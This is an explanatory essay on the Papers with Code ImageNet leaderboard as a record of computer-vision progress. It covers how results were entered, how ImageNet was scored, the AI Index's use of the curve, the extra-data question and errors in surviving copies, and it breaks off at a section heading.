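# The Papers with Code ImageNet leaderboard as a record of progress in computer vision

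## What the leaderboard was and how it was made

Papers with Code was a free website that collected results from machine-learning papers and ranked them in tables called leaderboards, each covering one task on one dataset. The ImageNet leaderboard ranked image-recognition models by the share of pictures they labelled correctly in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Until the site closed in July 2025, researchers used the leaderboard to chart progress in computer vision, as did the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on artificial intelligence. How well it recorded that progress depends on what the scores measured and who entered them.

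### ImageNet and its challenge

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect photographs for most of the nouns in English. By August 2014 it had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). A score "on ImageNet", though, nearly always refers to a smaller set that the organisers selected for an annual competition. This set has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training models, 50,000 for validation (trying a model out during development) and 100,000 for the final test. It has stayed the same since 2012.

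The organisers filled each category by typing its name into image search engines, in English and several other languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check the results. A worker saw a batch of pictures with a definition, such as that of a strawberry, and marked the pictures that contained one. Several workers voted on each picture. They didn't have to choose among the thousand names or list what else was in the photograph, so every picture got exactly one label. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

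The competition ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Teams trained their programs on the training images, ran them on test images whose labels the organisers withheld, and sent the predictions to a server for scoring. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists the winning error for each year, which fell from 28% in 2010 to 2.3% in 2017. The biggest drop, from 26% to 16%, came in 2012. That year's winning team, SuperVision, used a deep neural network with 60 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

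The organisers announced on their ImageNet (2017) workshop page that the 2017 competition would be the last. According to the ImageNet (2017) challenge page, they passed the hosting to Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, on 26 July, the day of the workshop. Researchers kept publishing ImageNet scores, but there was no longer a yearly ranking with an official winner.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

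Having a single label per image complicates scoring. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph that contains both a strawberry and an apple but is labeled only "strawberry". Suppose a model's five most probable labels for it are, in order, apple, strawberry, fig, lemon and pomegranate. Under top-5 accuracy the model is right, because "strawberry" is among the five. Under top-1 accuracy only the first guess counts, so the model is wrong even though the picture contains an apple.

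The organisers wrote the rule as a formula for error, which is simply one minus accuracy:

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of images, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if the model's guess j for image i matches the recorded label and 1 if it does not. For top-5 error, j runs from 1 to 5, and an image counts as correct if any of the five guesses matches. For top-1 error, j is always 1.

The organisers preferred top-5 because it does not penalise a model for naming an object that nobody had labelled. They had also tried top-1, found that it put the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 used top-5 alone. The Papers with Code table ranked models by top-1 instead. There was a good case for this by 2017, when the best four teams in the main classification track had top-5 errors between 2.25% and 2.96%, which left little room to tell models apart. Top-1 spreads models out more, but it can penalise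 a model for naming an object that is in the image but unlabelled.

Nearly all the scores in the table come from the validation set, not the test set, probably because validation scores are easier to obtain. The competition's development kit includes the labels for the 50,000 validation images, so anyone can compute a score privately, as often as they like. A test score requires a submission to whoever holds the labels. In 2017 a team could enter results for at most five algorithms, and the organisers published no results until after the deadline. Once earlier papers had reported validation scores, later authors needed them too for comparison.

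The organisers split one pool of photographs at random into validation and test images, so the validation set is not inherently easier. Unlike the test set, however, it lets a developer try many versions of a model, keep the one that does best, and publish that same score as the result.

### The site and its founders

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor founded Papers with Code. Stojnic had been an early core developer at Wikipedia, and Taylor had worked as a machine-learning engineer in sports betting and finance, according to Entrepreneur First, a start-up programme that lists their company, Atlas ML. The trade publication DevClass says the site started in 2018.

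Papers with Code began by matching papers with their code and added leaderboards a little later. Its developers created their program for importing results on 7 December 2018, according to the repository details in Ecosyste.ms' *sota-extractor*. Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019) reported that the site had more than 500 leaderboards by February 2019. Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) confirmed that the site joined Facebook's AI research division in December 2019.

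The site grew quickly. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, summarise a talk that Stojnic gave at a Stanford workshop on 30 October 2019. According to their summary, the site then had more than 120,000 papers, 23,000 of them with code, and more than 2,500 leaderboards, which used "manually annotated tasks and datasets with some automation".

### How scores got into the tables

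Papers with Code imported some rows in bulk using *sota-extractor*, a set of small programs that converted other people's collections of results into a common format. One collection came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had annotated results on a small number of tasks. Another was RedditSota, a list of the best methods across machine learning.

People did most of the later work by typing numbers into a form. Researchers could submit results for their own papers, and volunteers added results from papers they had read. In its first newsletter, Papers with Code thanked several of these volunteers by user name, along with "hundreds of other contributors".

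The founders knew the weakness of this method. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), which they co-wrote, calls human annotation "laborious and error-prone" and presents a program to help with it. The program, also called AxCell, starts from a paper's source file and picks out the tables that seem to contain results. It then classifies each table's cells as, for example, the name of a dataset, a metric, or a model from the paper itself or from someone else's. Finally, it tries to link each number to a leaderboard. From a 2019 paper on a model called EfficientNet, for example, it should extract the record "Image Classification, ImageNet, Top 1 Accuracy, 84.4%".

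The last step is a piece of simple probability. The program gathers clues for each number, such as "acc" in a column heading or the name of a dataset in the caption. It treats the clues as independent of one another, so the probability of the whole set of clues E, if the number belongs to leaderboard k, is the product of the separate probabilities:

p(E | k) = ∏ p(e | k), taken over every clue e in E

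It then compares all the leaderboards it knows and scores each by its share of the total.

When Kardas and colleagues tested AxCell on 2,291 of the site's leaderboards, 37.4% of the complete records it extracted were correct, and it found 23.2% of the records it should have found. The program was too inaccurate to fill the tables unattended. On the live site, a person selected a number in a paper's results table, AxCell suggested the five most likely leaderboards, and the person chose among them. Other users could then review and revise the entry.

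Authors and volunteers copied scores from papers onto the leaderboard, and nobody at Papers with Code had to run the models. The site's developers built separate tools for running models on public benchmarks, called sotabench, which Papers with Code still lists on its GitHub page, but leaderboard entries did not have to use them. Organisers of outside competitions could also upload scores for models with no paper. The instructions in Papers with Code's *paperswithcode.com API client* include a sample entry for "My Unpublished Model Name" with the paper field left blank.

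### One row, field by field

A copy of the ImageNet table, with roughly a thousand rows, survives at OpenCodePapers, a site that republishes the old leaderboards. One of the most complete rows is for Meta Pseudo Labels, a training method in which one neural network labels images for another to learn from.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Paper | Meta Pseudo Labels |
| Code | Link to an implementation |
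| Model | Meta Pseudo Labels (EfficientNet-L2) |
| Top-1 accuracy | 90.2% |
| Top-5 accuracy | 98.8% |
| Parameters | 480M |
| Operations | 95,040G |
| Date | 2020-03-23 |

These accuracies mean that, out of 50,000 validation images, the model's first guess matched the label on about 45,100, and the label was among its first five guesses on about 49,400. On the other roughly 4,300 of those 49,400 images, the label was the model's second to fifth guess. Some of these are cases like the strawberry and the apple, and the rest are plain mistakes. Most rows near the top of the table have no top-5 figure.

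The model, which is built on the EfficientNet-L2 network, has 480 million parameters. Its entry for operations, counted in billions of arithmetic steps, is 95,040. Another row, for a model built on the same network, lists only 585, in a different column, so the 95,040 probably measures something other than the work of classifying one photograph. These fields are empty in many rows.

Each row lists one version of a model, so one paper can have several rows. A 2022 paper on a model called MaxViT has more than a dozen, which differ in model size, image resolution and training data.

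The original table also marked models that used extra training data, but the OpenCodePapers copy omits this mark. *Evaluation Table Models*, part of Papers with Code's technical documentation, defines extra training data as additional data "not provided in the dataset used for other evaluations". Meta Pseudo Labels qualifies because it learned from a large set of unlabelled images outside ImageNet. The organisers of the 2017 competition had put entries that used outside data in a separate track, whereas Papers with Code ranked all entries together and relied on the mark to distinguish them. The field defaulted to "no" for results submitted through the site's programming interface, so a missing mark could mean either that the model used no extra data or that the submitter had left the field blank.

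The date matters most for anyone drawing a chart. The import format specified the paper's publication date, while competition organisers were told to give the evaluation date, which the site used to draw its progress graphs. Neither is the date someone entered the row. The leaderboards appeared only around the turn of 2019, so any row with an earlier date was added later from an old paper or collection. The completeness of the early record therefore depends on which old results people thought worth adding.

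### Closure, archives and successors

The site closed in late July 2025. Coursera, the online-course company, gives 24 July as the last day. CodeSOTA, a website that offers itself as a replacement, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July in *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. According to Coursera, Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond announced a partnership with Meta, Facebook's parent company, on the 25th to replace the site. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The day after the announcement, users noticed that the old address sent them to GitHub, the code-hosting service, and that the search function and leaderboards were gone. There had been no warning, according to a post on the research forum CSPaper. The address now leads to Hugging Face's page of trending papers, which did not bring back the leaderboards, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026).

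Papers with Code offered its data for download as a set of files, so the data remained available after the site closed. Ecosyste.ms' *Papers with code datasets* lists the files, one of which holds the evaluation tables, including ImageNet's. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* preserves copies from the end of July 2025, so anyone can still examine the tables in nearly their final state. The archive includes about 576,000 papers and 300,000 links between papers and code.

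In a June 2026 post on the discussion site Hacker News (2026), Niels Rogge of Hugging Face's open-source team presented a revival of Papers with Code at a new web address. AI agents now read the papers and generate the leaderboards, and Rogge wrote that he was verifying the results himself for the time being. He had started with a small number of prominent papers. One commenter, who said he had handled the original purchase for Facebook, complained that the company had "let the original community resource rot". Rogge's examples of new leaderboards included object detection and speech recognition, but not ImageNet.

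## The case for the table as a record of progress

The best reason to trust the ImageNet table is that the test stayed the same while the models changed almost completely. AlexNet, the network behind the winning 2012 entry, and CoCa, a Google model from 2022, sorted the same 50,000 validation photographs into the same 1,000 categories. Anyone with a copy of a model could repeat the measurement. The scores came from hundreds of papers, written at universities and competing companies. Facebook owned the website from the end of 2019, but the top model in the surviving copy of the table is from its rival Google.

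Researchers treated the table as the standard reference. In a review of image classification, Byerly and colleagues called Papers with Code "the best known record of the state-of-the-art methods". They organised the review around the table's 40 best ImageNet accuracies, which came from 22 papers. They knew other researchers had produced better labels for the images, but kept the original ones because the field still used those to compare its best models.

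### From AlexNet to CoCa

The table below gives nine steps in the rise of the top score. Most of the scores and dates come from OpenCodePapers' copy. It has no dates for AlexNet and VGG, so their years are those of the original papers. EfficientNet's score is the one AxCell uses as its example, and the date for Meta Pseudo Labels comes from the AI Index (2021).

| Date | Model | Top-1 accuracy | What was new |
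|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 63.3% | Deep convolutional network |
| 2014 | VGG | 76.3% | Many more layers |
| May 2019 | EfficientNet | 84.4% | Architecture search |
| June 2019 | FixResNeXt | 86.4% | Matching object sizes in training and testing |
| November 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | Self-training on unlabelled images |
| October 2020 | Vision Transformer (ViT-H/14) | 88.55% | Transformer in place of convolutions |
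| January 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | Self-training with a teacher that keeps learning |
| March 2022 | Model soups | 90.98% | Averaging several trained models into one |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | Training on images paired with text |

AlexNet and VGG are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a pattern such as an edge. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. AlexNet has eight layers with adjustable weights, and the largest version of VGG has 19.

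By 2019 researchers had automated part of network design. In architecture search, a program tries many arrangements of layers and keeps those that best balance accuracy against computation. The EfficientNet paper used such a search to find a small network, then enlarged it step by step.

The next gains owed a lot to extra images. FixResNeXt was first trained on Instagram photographs. Its developers then corrected a mismatch in scale, because the usual way of cropping training images makes objects look bigger in training than in testing. Noisy Student used self-training, in which a "teacher" network trained on ImageNet predicts labels for a huge set of unlabelled photographs. A "student" network, at least as large, then learns from both the real and the predicted labels, while the developers distort its images and switch off random parts of it to make the task harder. The student becomes the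 next teacher, and the cycle repeats. Meta Pseudo Labels also adjusts the teacher during training, according to how well the student does on images with real labels.

The Vision Transformer uses a design from language processing. It cuts a picture into small square patches and handles them like the words of a sentence, so that every patch can draw on information from every other patch from the first layer on. CoCa, also a transformer, was trained on pictures with accompanying text, both to match each picture to its text and to write captions, and was then fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. Model soups fine-tuned a model several times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights, which raises accuracy without making the model slower to run.

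Two of the nine were not outright records. A Facebook model trained on Instagram images had scored higher than EfficientNet the year before, and the Vision Transformer scored 0.06 points below an entry dated 19 days earlier. But later records used both designs. Noisy Student and Meta Pseudo Labels used an enlarged EfficientNet, and one of the two Model soups entries above 90.9% is a Vision Transformer.

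The leaderboard dates Meta Pseudo Labels to 23 March 2020, ten months before the date in the AI Index. Meta Pseudo Labels was probably posted in March, with the 90.2% added in a later version. If the copy's own dates are plotted, the record jumps in March 2020 and then stays the same for two years, and the Vision Transformer appears to have arrived more than a point and a half below it.

Over the whole series, the error rate fell from 36.7% to 9.0%. Accuracy rose 13 points in the two years from AlexNet to VGG, but only 2.6 points in the two and a half years from Noisy Student to CoCa. Points exaggerate the slowdown, however, because a model that is already right on 88% of images has few errors left to remove. VGG made 35% fewer errors than AlexNet, and CoCa made 22% fewer than Noisy Student. By that measure, later progress was still substantial, provided that the remaining errors were real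 mistakes by the models.

The lower rows also show that smaller models became more accurate, which a curve of record scores leaves out. AlexNet has 62 million parameters, while MobileViTv3-XXS, a 2022 model for phones, has 1.2 million and scores 71.0%, nearly eight points higher. The smallest EfficientNet equals VGG's 76.3% with 5.3 million parameters. Higher in the table, FixResNeXt needed 829 million parameters to reach 86.4% in 2019. Three years later, a version of TinyViT reached 86.5% with 21 million, although it learned from a larger model. These comparisons are possible only because researchers kept reporting results for small models on the same test as the record holders.

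A fixed test also let researchers track the cost of training. The AI Index used results from DAWNBench, a Stanford project that recorded the price of training a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. One entrant paid about $1,100 in October 2017, and by 2020 the price had fallen to $7.43. These figures come from outside the leaderboard, but they support the same view of ImageNet as a shared measure for many groups.

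### How the AI Index used the curve

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* brought the curve to policymakers and journalists. It plotted the best published validation scores since 2012 and linked to the Papers with Code leaderboard. It described the curve as "a proxy for broader progress in supervised learning for image recognition", meaning learning from labelled examples. It distinguished models that used only ImageNet's training images from three recent ones that used extra data.

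For the 2021 edition, the editors named a literature review, not the leaderboard, as their source for ImageNet. According to their appendix, they dated each paper by its first posting but took its score from the latest version, which can produce the same dating error as on the leaderboard. From 2014 on they counted only single models tested on one crop of each picture, since averaging over several crops or several models usually raises the score. For the three earliest models, including AlexNet, they used ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. The curve therefore starts from a somewhat flattering figure and, if anything, understates the early gains.

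That edition's headline figure, 90.2%, matches the leaderboard. The agreement is reassuring but only a partial check, because the editors wrote that they used Papers with Code to track technical progress where they could.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) produces the AI Index. The chapter page for the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2022), still lists a chart of ImageNet top-1 accuracy. One of the main findings of the *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) is that the top systems on nine of its ten benchmarks had trained on extra data.

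Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* credits Papers With Code and arXiv, the website where researchers post their papers, as sources for its ImageNet chart. It gives the best score as 91.0%, up 27.7 points over a decade from AlexNet's 63.3%, but up only 0.1 points over the last year. That implies a best score of about 90.9% in 2021. OpenCodePapers' copy of the leaderboard has no row dated 2021 above 90.2%, so either the editors took that year's score from a paper or the copy has lost a row.

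Readers of these editions could easily misunderstand what the test was. The 2021 edition describes ImageNet as more than 14 million images in 200 classes, and the 2023 edition as the same number in 20,000 categories, but the scores come from a test of 50,000 images in 1,000 categories. A reader of the 2023 edition might well conclude that computers could tell 20,000 kinds of object apart with 91% accuracy.

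Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* dropped the separate ImageNet chart. The report listed ImageNet among 15 benchmarks it had removed, mainly because of saturation, meaning that scores had come so close to the maximum that further improvement was difficult. It suggested that scores on such tests might have stalled because AI capabilities had reached a plateau or because researchers had moved on to harder problems.

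The best ImageNet score had improved by 1.54% since 2022, and only two other tests on the list showed any improvement. If that is a percentage of the earlier 91.0%, the new best score was about 92.4%, which is higher than any row in OpenCodePapers' copy. The editors therefore judged that small further gains were no longer worth a chart, even though the record was still improving.

### The human baseline

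The AI Index still includes ImageNet. Its 2024 edition has a chart that compares the best AI systems with people on nine tests, and one line shows ImageNet top-5 accuracy. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has no ImageNet section in its technical performance chapter but keeps this line, as does Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

To put different tests on one scale, the editors divide the best model's score in each year by the human score:

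relative performance = 100 × (best model's score / human score)

A value of 105% means that the model's score is 5% higher than the human one. The 2021 edition gives the human error on ImageNet as 5.1%, so human top-5 accuracy is 94.9%. On this basis, AlexNet's 84.6% becomes 89%, and the 99.02% listed for Microsoft's Florence in OpenCodePapers' copy becomes 104%. Even a perfect model would reach only 105.4%, so the line can hardly rise any further, whatever happens in computer vision. Dividing the accuracies also obscures how far the error fell, since Florence's error is less than a fifth of the human one.

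According to the AI Index, the human error rate of 5.1% comes from one Stanford graduate student, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. That rate means about 77 mistakes. With a sample of that size, chance in the choice of images alone gives a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way. This margin doesn't account for differences between people, which can't be measured from a single volunteer. The editors acknowledged these limits, noting in 2019 that the figure did not represent a large population and calling it "a very rough baseline" in 2021.

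By 2024 the editors were less cautious, writing that AI had surpassed the human baseline for image classification in 2015, the year Microsoft announced that its residual networks had done so. The 2026 edition lists ImageNet among the tests on which leading systems "meet or exceed established human performance levels". The data support a narrower claim, that the best models match ImageNet's labels more often than one practised student did when each has five guesses. The student's result is still a useful rough marker, because Florence's lead of four points is well outside the sampling margin.

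### Our World in Data

Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on long-run global trends, used the leaderboard more directly. Its chart *ImageNet* (2024) lists Papers with Code as its only source, with "major processing" by the website's staff. The staff last updated the chart on 23 July 2024, a year before the leaderboard closed.

The chart's subtitle is "Top-performing AI systems in labeling images". The accompanying explanation of top-1 accuracy assumes every picture has one right answer, so a reader would not learn from it about photographs like the one with a strawberry and an apple.

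The AI Index of 2019 used the curve as a proxy for progress in one branch of image recognition. Stanford HAI used it in 2023 as a measure of "current image classification capabilities", and Our World in Data presents it as the performance of the best AI systems at labelling images. The table best supports the 2019 reading, because its scores come from one collection of photographs with a fixed list of labels. Any wider claim needs evidence that the gains carry over to other pictures.

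### The tests that took ImageNet's place

The 2025 edition of the AI Index used two benchmarks for image and video understanding: VCR, which tests common-sense reasoning about what is happening in a picture, and MVBench, which has questions about short videos. The 2026 edition keeps MVBench and adds Video-MMMU. The main still-image test in the 2026 edition is MMMU, a set of university-level questions that combine pictures and text, which the editors place under reasoning, not vision.

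These tests require models to do much more than assign a label. MVBench covers movement and the order of events, and the best model in the 2026 edition averages 74.1%. Video-MMMU has 300 educational videos in six disciplines, averaging more than eight minutes each. Some questions are about a detail in the video, others are about the idea behind it, and the hardest require the model to apply what the video taught to a new case. In Stanford HAI's reported results up to 2025, the best model scored 66%, against 74.4% for people. The test also measures how much scores improve after watching the video. Human experts gained 33.1 points and the best model gained 15.6.

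None of these tests continues the ImageNet series, because scores on questions about videos can't be compared with accuracy at labelling photos. They are also unlikely to last as long. The 2026 AI Index reports that tests designed to stay difficult for years now saturate within months, whereas ImageNet had its own chart in the Index until 2023, eleven years after AlexNet.

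## Whether the rows can be compared and trusted

The leaderboard ranked all its models in one list, although some were trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and others were first trained on three billion more. The list therefore arguably compares companies' photo collections as much as their methods. A more basic concern is that some rows may have the wrong date or details, or may have gone missing.

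### Where the extra images came from

The smallest source of extra data was ImageNet-21k (called ImageNet-22k in some papers), the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million photographs, which is public. Google's two far larger sets, JFT-300M and JFT-3B, have 300 million and 3 billion images and are private. Facebook's researchers used photographs from Instagram, with the users' hashtags as rough labels. Others used images from the open web, many of which come with "alt text" that describes them for people who can't see them. Byerly, Kalganova and Ott write in *The Current State of the Art in Deep Learning for Image Classification* that the developers of the ALIGN model downloaded 1.8 billion such images and filtered the text only lightly.

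Developers usually use a big collection for pre-training. They first train a network on the big set, whose labels need not match ImageNet's. They then replace the network's last layer with one that has an output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and continue training on ImageNet. The earlier layers already respond to features such as fur, wheels and leaves, so the network learns more from each ImageNet picture. Image-text pairs have no class labels, so ALIGN's developers trained a network to turn each picture and each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its own text and different lists for mismatched pairs.

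Noisy Student and Meta Pseudo Labels both use self-training, in which a teacher network predicts labels for extra, unlabelled images. *Self-Training With Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification* (Xie, 2020) used 300 million such images. The same 66-million-parameter network, EfficientNet-B7, scored 84.4% after ordinary training and 86.9% after Noisy Student training.

### How much the extra data added

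The cleanest way to measure the effect is to keep the network the same and change the data. MaxViT's developers did this, and OpenCodePapers' copy of the leaderboard preserves their scores. MaxViT-L is a larger version of MaxViT-B, and the pixel figure is the width of the input images.

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first | JFT first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-B, 512 pixels | 86.7% | 88.38% | 88.82% |
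| MaxViT-L, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 88.32% | 89.12% |

Pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised MaxViT-B's accuracy by 1.68 points, or 840 more validation images classified correctly. Using JFT instead added another 0.44 points, or 220 images, so ImageNet-21k, which is public, provided about four-fifths of the gain from JFT. CAFormer-B36 and MViTv2-L, also in the copy, gained similar amounts from ImageNet-21k (1.7 and 2.1 points). Pre-training also takes more computation, so the extra images may not account for the whole gain.

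Larger networks benefit more from extra data. At 384 pixels, MaxViT-L beats MaxViT-B by only 0.06 points when both are trained only on ImageNet, but by 0.43 points when both are pretrained on JFT.

### Two curves for two questions

The AI Index has plotted models with and without extra training data separately since 2019. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* gives the best scores as 90.2% with extra data and 86.5% without, and Stanford HAI's 2023 edition gives 91.0% and 88.5%. The gap narrowed from 3.7 points to 2.5 because the score without extra data rose by 2.0 points and the score with it by only 0.8. If both figures are right, methods were still improving even when the training images stayed the same.

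Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* also found that the top systems on nine of its ten benchmarks used extra data. The editors wrote that this trend "implicitly favors private sector actors with access to vast datasets". Outsiders can't repeat training that used a private collection or check whether the collection contains near-copies of ImageNet's validation photographs.

Defenders of a single ranking can reply that learning from more data is itself progress. ImageNet became important because of its size. Earlier datasets mostly had tens of thousands of images, according to Byerly and colleagues, so anyone who discounts a score because the model learned from a bigger dataset should discount AlexNet's breakthrough too. Using more data also takes skill. The MaxViT scores show that enlarging a network can bring almost no benefit without more images, and Noisy Student depended on finding a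 way to learn from unlabelled photographs.

This reply holds if the question is how accurately the best available system can label these photographs, which the curve with extra data shows. That curve is a poor guide to whether researchers have found better learning methods, since a company can also raise its rank by collecting more pictures. The curve without extra data is a better guide because it shows how accurate systems can become using the same 1.28 million images. Gains on this curve can still come from bigger networks and longer training as well as better methods.

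### What else separated the leaders

Byerly and colleagues' review of the top 40 rows, from about 2021, shows that the models were not all trained on the same data. Of the 40, 28 used extra data, including all of the top 25, and the top four each used three billion images. The best model without extra data, a transformer called VOLO, ranked 26th with 87.1% accuracy.

The networks also differed in size, from 30 million parameters to 14.7 billion. Size and data could partly substitute for each other. VOLO reached 87.1% with 296 million parameters, and a version of EfficientNet reached the same score with 66 million parameters and 300 million extra images. But larger networks did not always score higher. Noisy Student, with 480 million parameters, scored 88.4%, slightly more than a network with 7.2 billion parameters and the same number of extra images.

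No single design won everywhere, either. Nine of the 22 papers in the review used no transformers, and a model at rank 17 used neither transformers nor convolutions. Some gains came purely from the training procedure. The network NFNet-F5 scored 86.3% without extra data. In a follow-up, some of its developers and their colleagues raised that to 86.78% by training it on several randomly distorted copies of each picture in every batch, instead of one. The network was the same size in both cases, so this is one of the few pairs of rows that isolate a single improvement.

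The top model in the review was CoAtNet-7, a Google network that combines convolutions with a transformer and scored 90.88%. Training it took 20,100 core-days on Google's own AI chips. Byerly and colleagues estimated that this much computing would cost over $300,000 at published prices, and that the same training would take about 18 years on a high-end consumer graphics card. They concluded that large companies now dominated the top of the table. They proposed building new public datasets of intermediate size, including some larger than ImageNet but smaller than the companies' private collections.

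Two neighbouring rows in the table rarely show which method is better, because the models may differ in data, size, image resolution and training all at once. Comparisons that isolate a method are usually made within one paper, or in a follow-up that reused an earlier network.

### Whether the extra-data mark was right

A reader could separate the two kinds of model only if the extra-data mark was accurate, and there is reason to doubt that it was. Papers With Code 2, a community site built from the old site's archived data, ranks 26 models by top-5 accuracy on its *Image Classification on ImageNet* page. The top three, Florence, Meta Pseudo Labels and BiT-L, are all wrongly marked "No" in the column for extra data. Microsoft trained Florence on image-text pairs from the web, Meta Pseudo Labels used 300 million extra images, and BiT-L's developers pre-trained it on a larger collection.

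The same page has "Yes" under extra training data for three early networks, AlexNet, OverFeat and VGG. This looks wrong for OverFeat and VGG, since their developers trained them on the competition's own images. It is defensible for AlexNet, because its scores come from averaging seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole ImageNet collection as it stood in 2011. Even the first point on the record curve therefore depends partly on extra data, and a curve limited to models trained only on the competition's images would start a little lower.

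All 22 rows that link to a paper are marked "No", and three of the four rows without one are marked "Yes". This pattern is suspicious because a default value would produce it, either in the archived data or in the program that built the new page. The original site's programming interface also defaulted to "no", so the fault could be older than the copy.

The AI Index's charts suggest that the original marks were better, at least in early 2021. Its 2021 top-5 chart credits Papers with Code as a source. The best score with extra data in that chart is 98.8%, the same as Meta Pseudo Labels', and the best without is 97.9%. If the editors had relied on marks like those at Papers With Code 2, they would have put 98.8% on the wrong line. But they may have corrected the marks themselves, so the chart doesn't prove what the original site showed.

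The mark also matters for the 88.5% that Stanford HAI reported as the best score without extra data. The model's name is not on the chart, but three rows dated before 2023 in OpenCodePapers' copy have exactly that score. One is a version of EfficientNet that used 300 million extra images, and another is OpenCLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs. That leaves ViTAE-H + MAE, a transformer from February 2022 with 644 million parameters. MAE, or masked autoencoding, trains a network to fill in hidden parts of each picture, so the network can be trained on ImageNet's images before their labels are used.

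ViTAE-H is the likely source, but only by elimination, and its row does not show whether the developers also used ImageNet-21k at some stage. If they did, the true figure without extra data would be lower, and part of the apparent narrowing of the gap between the two curves would come from misclassifying this model.

### A score dated ten months too early

Successive versions of *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Xie and colleagues, 2020) confirm that its 90.2% came well after March 2020, the date on the leaderboard. An early version reported only 86.9%, below the 88.4% that Noisy Student had already reached.

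The early experiment also used a modified method, because keeping the teacher and student networks in memory together, as the full method does, was impractical for large networks. Pham and colleagues first trained a large teacher and stored its predictions, then used a small extra network to adjust them as the student learned.

The 90.2% result appears in the 2021 conference version of *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021), which describes it as 1.6 points better than the existing state of the art. The previous best must therefore have been about 88.6%. This matches an EfficientNet result of 88.61% in OpenCodePapers' copy, dated 3 October 2020. A paper from March 2020 could hardly have included that comparison, so the AI Index's date of January 2021 is much better.

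Any other paper whose results improved in a revision could have the same fault. One likely case is BEiT, a transformer with a row at 88.60% dated June 2021. Byerly and colleagues' review covers at least one paper from July 2021 but lists BEiT only at 86.3%. Either the higher score came in a revision or nobody had yet added it to the leaderboard.

### Wrong details and missing rows

Because the review records what the leaderboard contained years before the site closed, it can also be used to check OpenCodePapers' copy. Of the review's 40 rows, 34 are still in the copy, all with the same top-1 accuracy. This suggests that the most important column survived intact, though it does not prove that the scores match the original papers.

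Other columns are less reliable. The copy lists the transformer CaiT-M-48 with 438 million parameters and 377.3 billion operations, but Byerly and colleagues list it with 356 million parameters. The copy's figures are those of NFNet-F6, another network with the same 86.5% accuracy, so somebody probably read the wrong line of a results table. BEiT's 86.3% row has a similar problem, with 86 million parameters in the copy and 307 million in the review.

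At least one row seems to be listed under the wrong paper. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* introduced a network called ConvNeXt, whose own best entry is 87.8%. The table also lists an 88.36% entry under that paper, with a name that joins a Vision Transformer, a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt. Apparently somebody combined the three networks and filed the result under the ConvNeXt paper. None of these errors affects the record curve, but they would mislead anyone who used the table to study how accuracy depends on size.

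The missing rows affect the curve. Six of the review's 40 rows are absent from the copy, including the top four, with scores from 90.35% to 90.88%. The copy still lists smaller versions of CoAtNet, so not all of the papers disappeared. Model soups raised the record by only 0.10 points, or about 50 images, in March 2022 because CoAtNet-7 had already scored 90.88%. This explains why the AI Index found an improvement of only 0.1 points in 2022. Without the CoAtNet-7 row, the gain seems to be 0.78 points.

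The two surviving copies also differ. OpenCodePapers lists a top-5 accuracy of 98.0% for FixResNeXt, which would place it fourth on Papers With Code 2, but that site doesn't list the model.

### The dispute over the last record

The highest score in OpenCodePapers' copy is CoCa's 91.0%, but the gain for 2023 in Stanford HAI's 2024 edition implies a later record of about 92.4%. The leading candidate for that record is OmniVec, a November 2023 model by two researchers at a company called TensorTour (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023). It is a single network for many kinds of data, with separate input and output stages for each task and a shared trunk in the middle. The date fits, and the paper's archived entry lists image classification among its tasks. OmniVec does appear in OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on iNaturalist 2018*, with 93.8% on a separate test of plant and animal photographs.

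The ImageNet copy has a row dated January 2024 for OmniVec's successor, OmniVec2, with a score of 89.3%. If OmniVec scored 92.4%, its successor did about three points worse on the same test. That is possible, because a network built for many tasks may be less accurate on one of them, but it is odd enough that the match in date should not settle the question.

The AI Index and the surviving copy conflict, so the last record on the leaderboard is unsettled for now. If OmniVec did have a row at 92.4%, somebody may have removed it from the live site, where users could revise entries, or it may have been lost in copying, as CoAtNet-7 may have been. The best place to check whether either row was still there at the end is Hugging Face's archive of the evaluation tables from the site's last days, though it would not show who removed a row or why.

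## Whether the later gains meant better vision

A higher score did not necessarily mean better vision, even when the leaderboard recorded it correctly. A small lead can be due to chance, and a model can gain points by learning the quirks of ImageNet's labels. Both problems are worst near the top of the table, where the AI Index judged ImageNet to be saturated.

### How small a lead can be and still mean something

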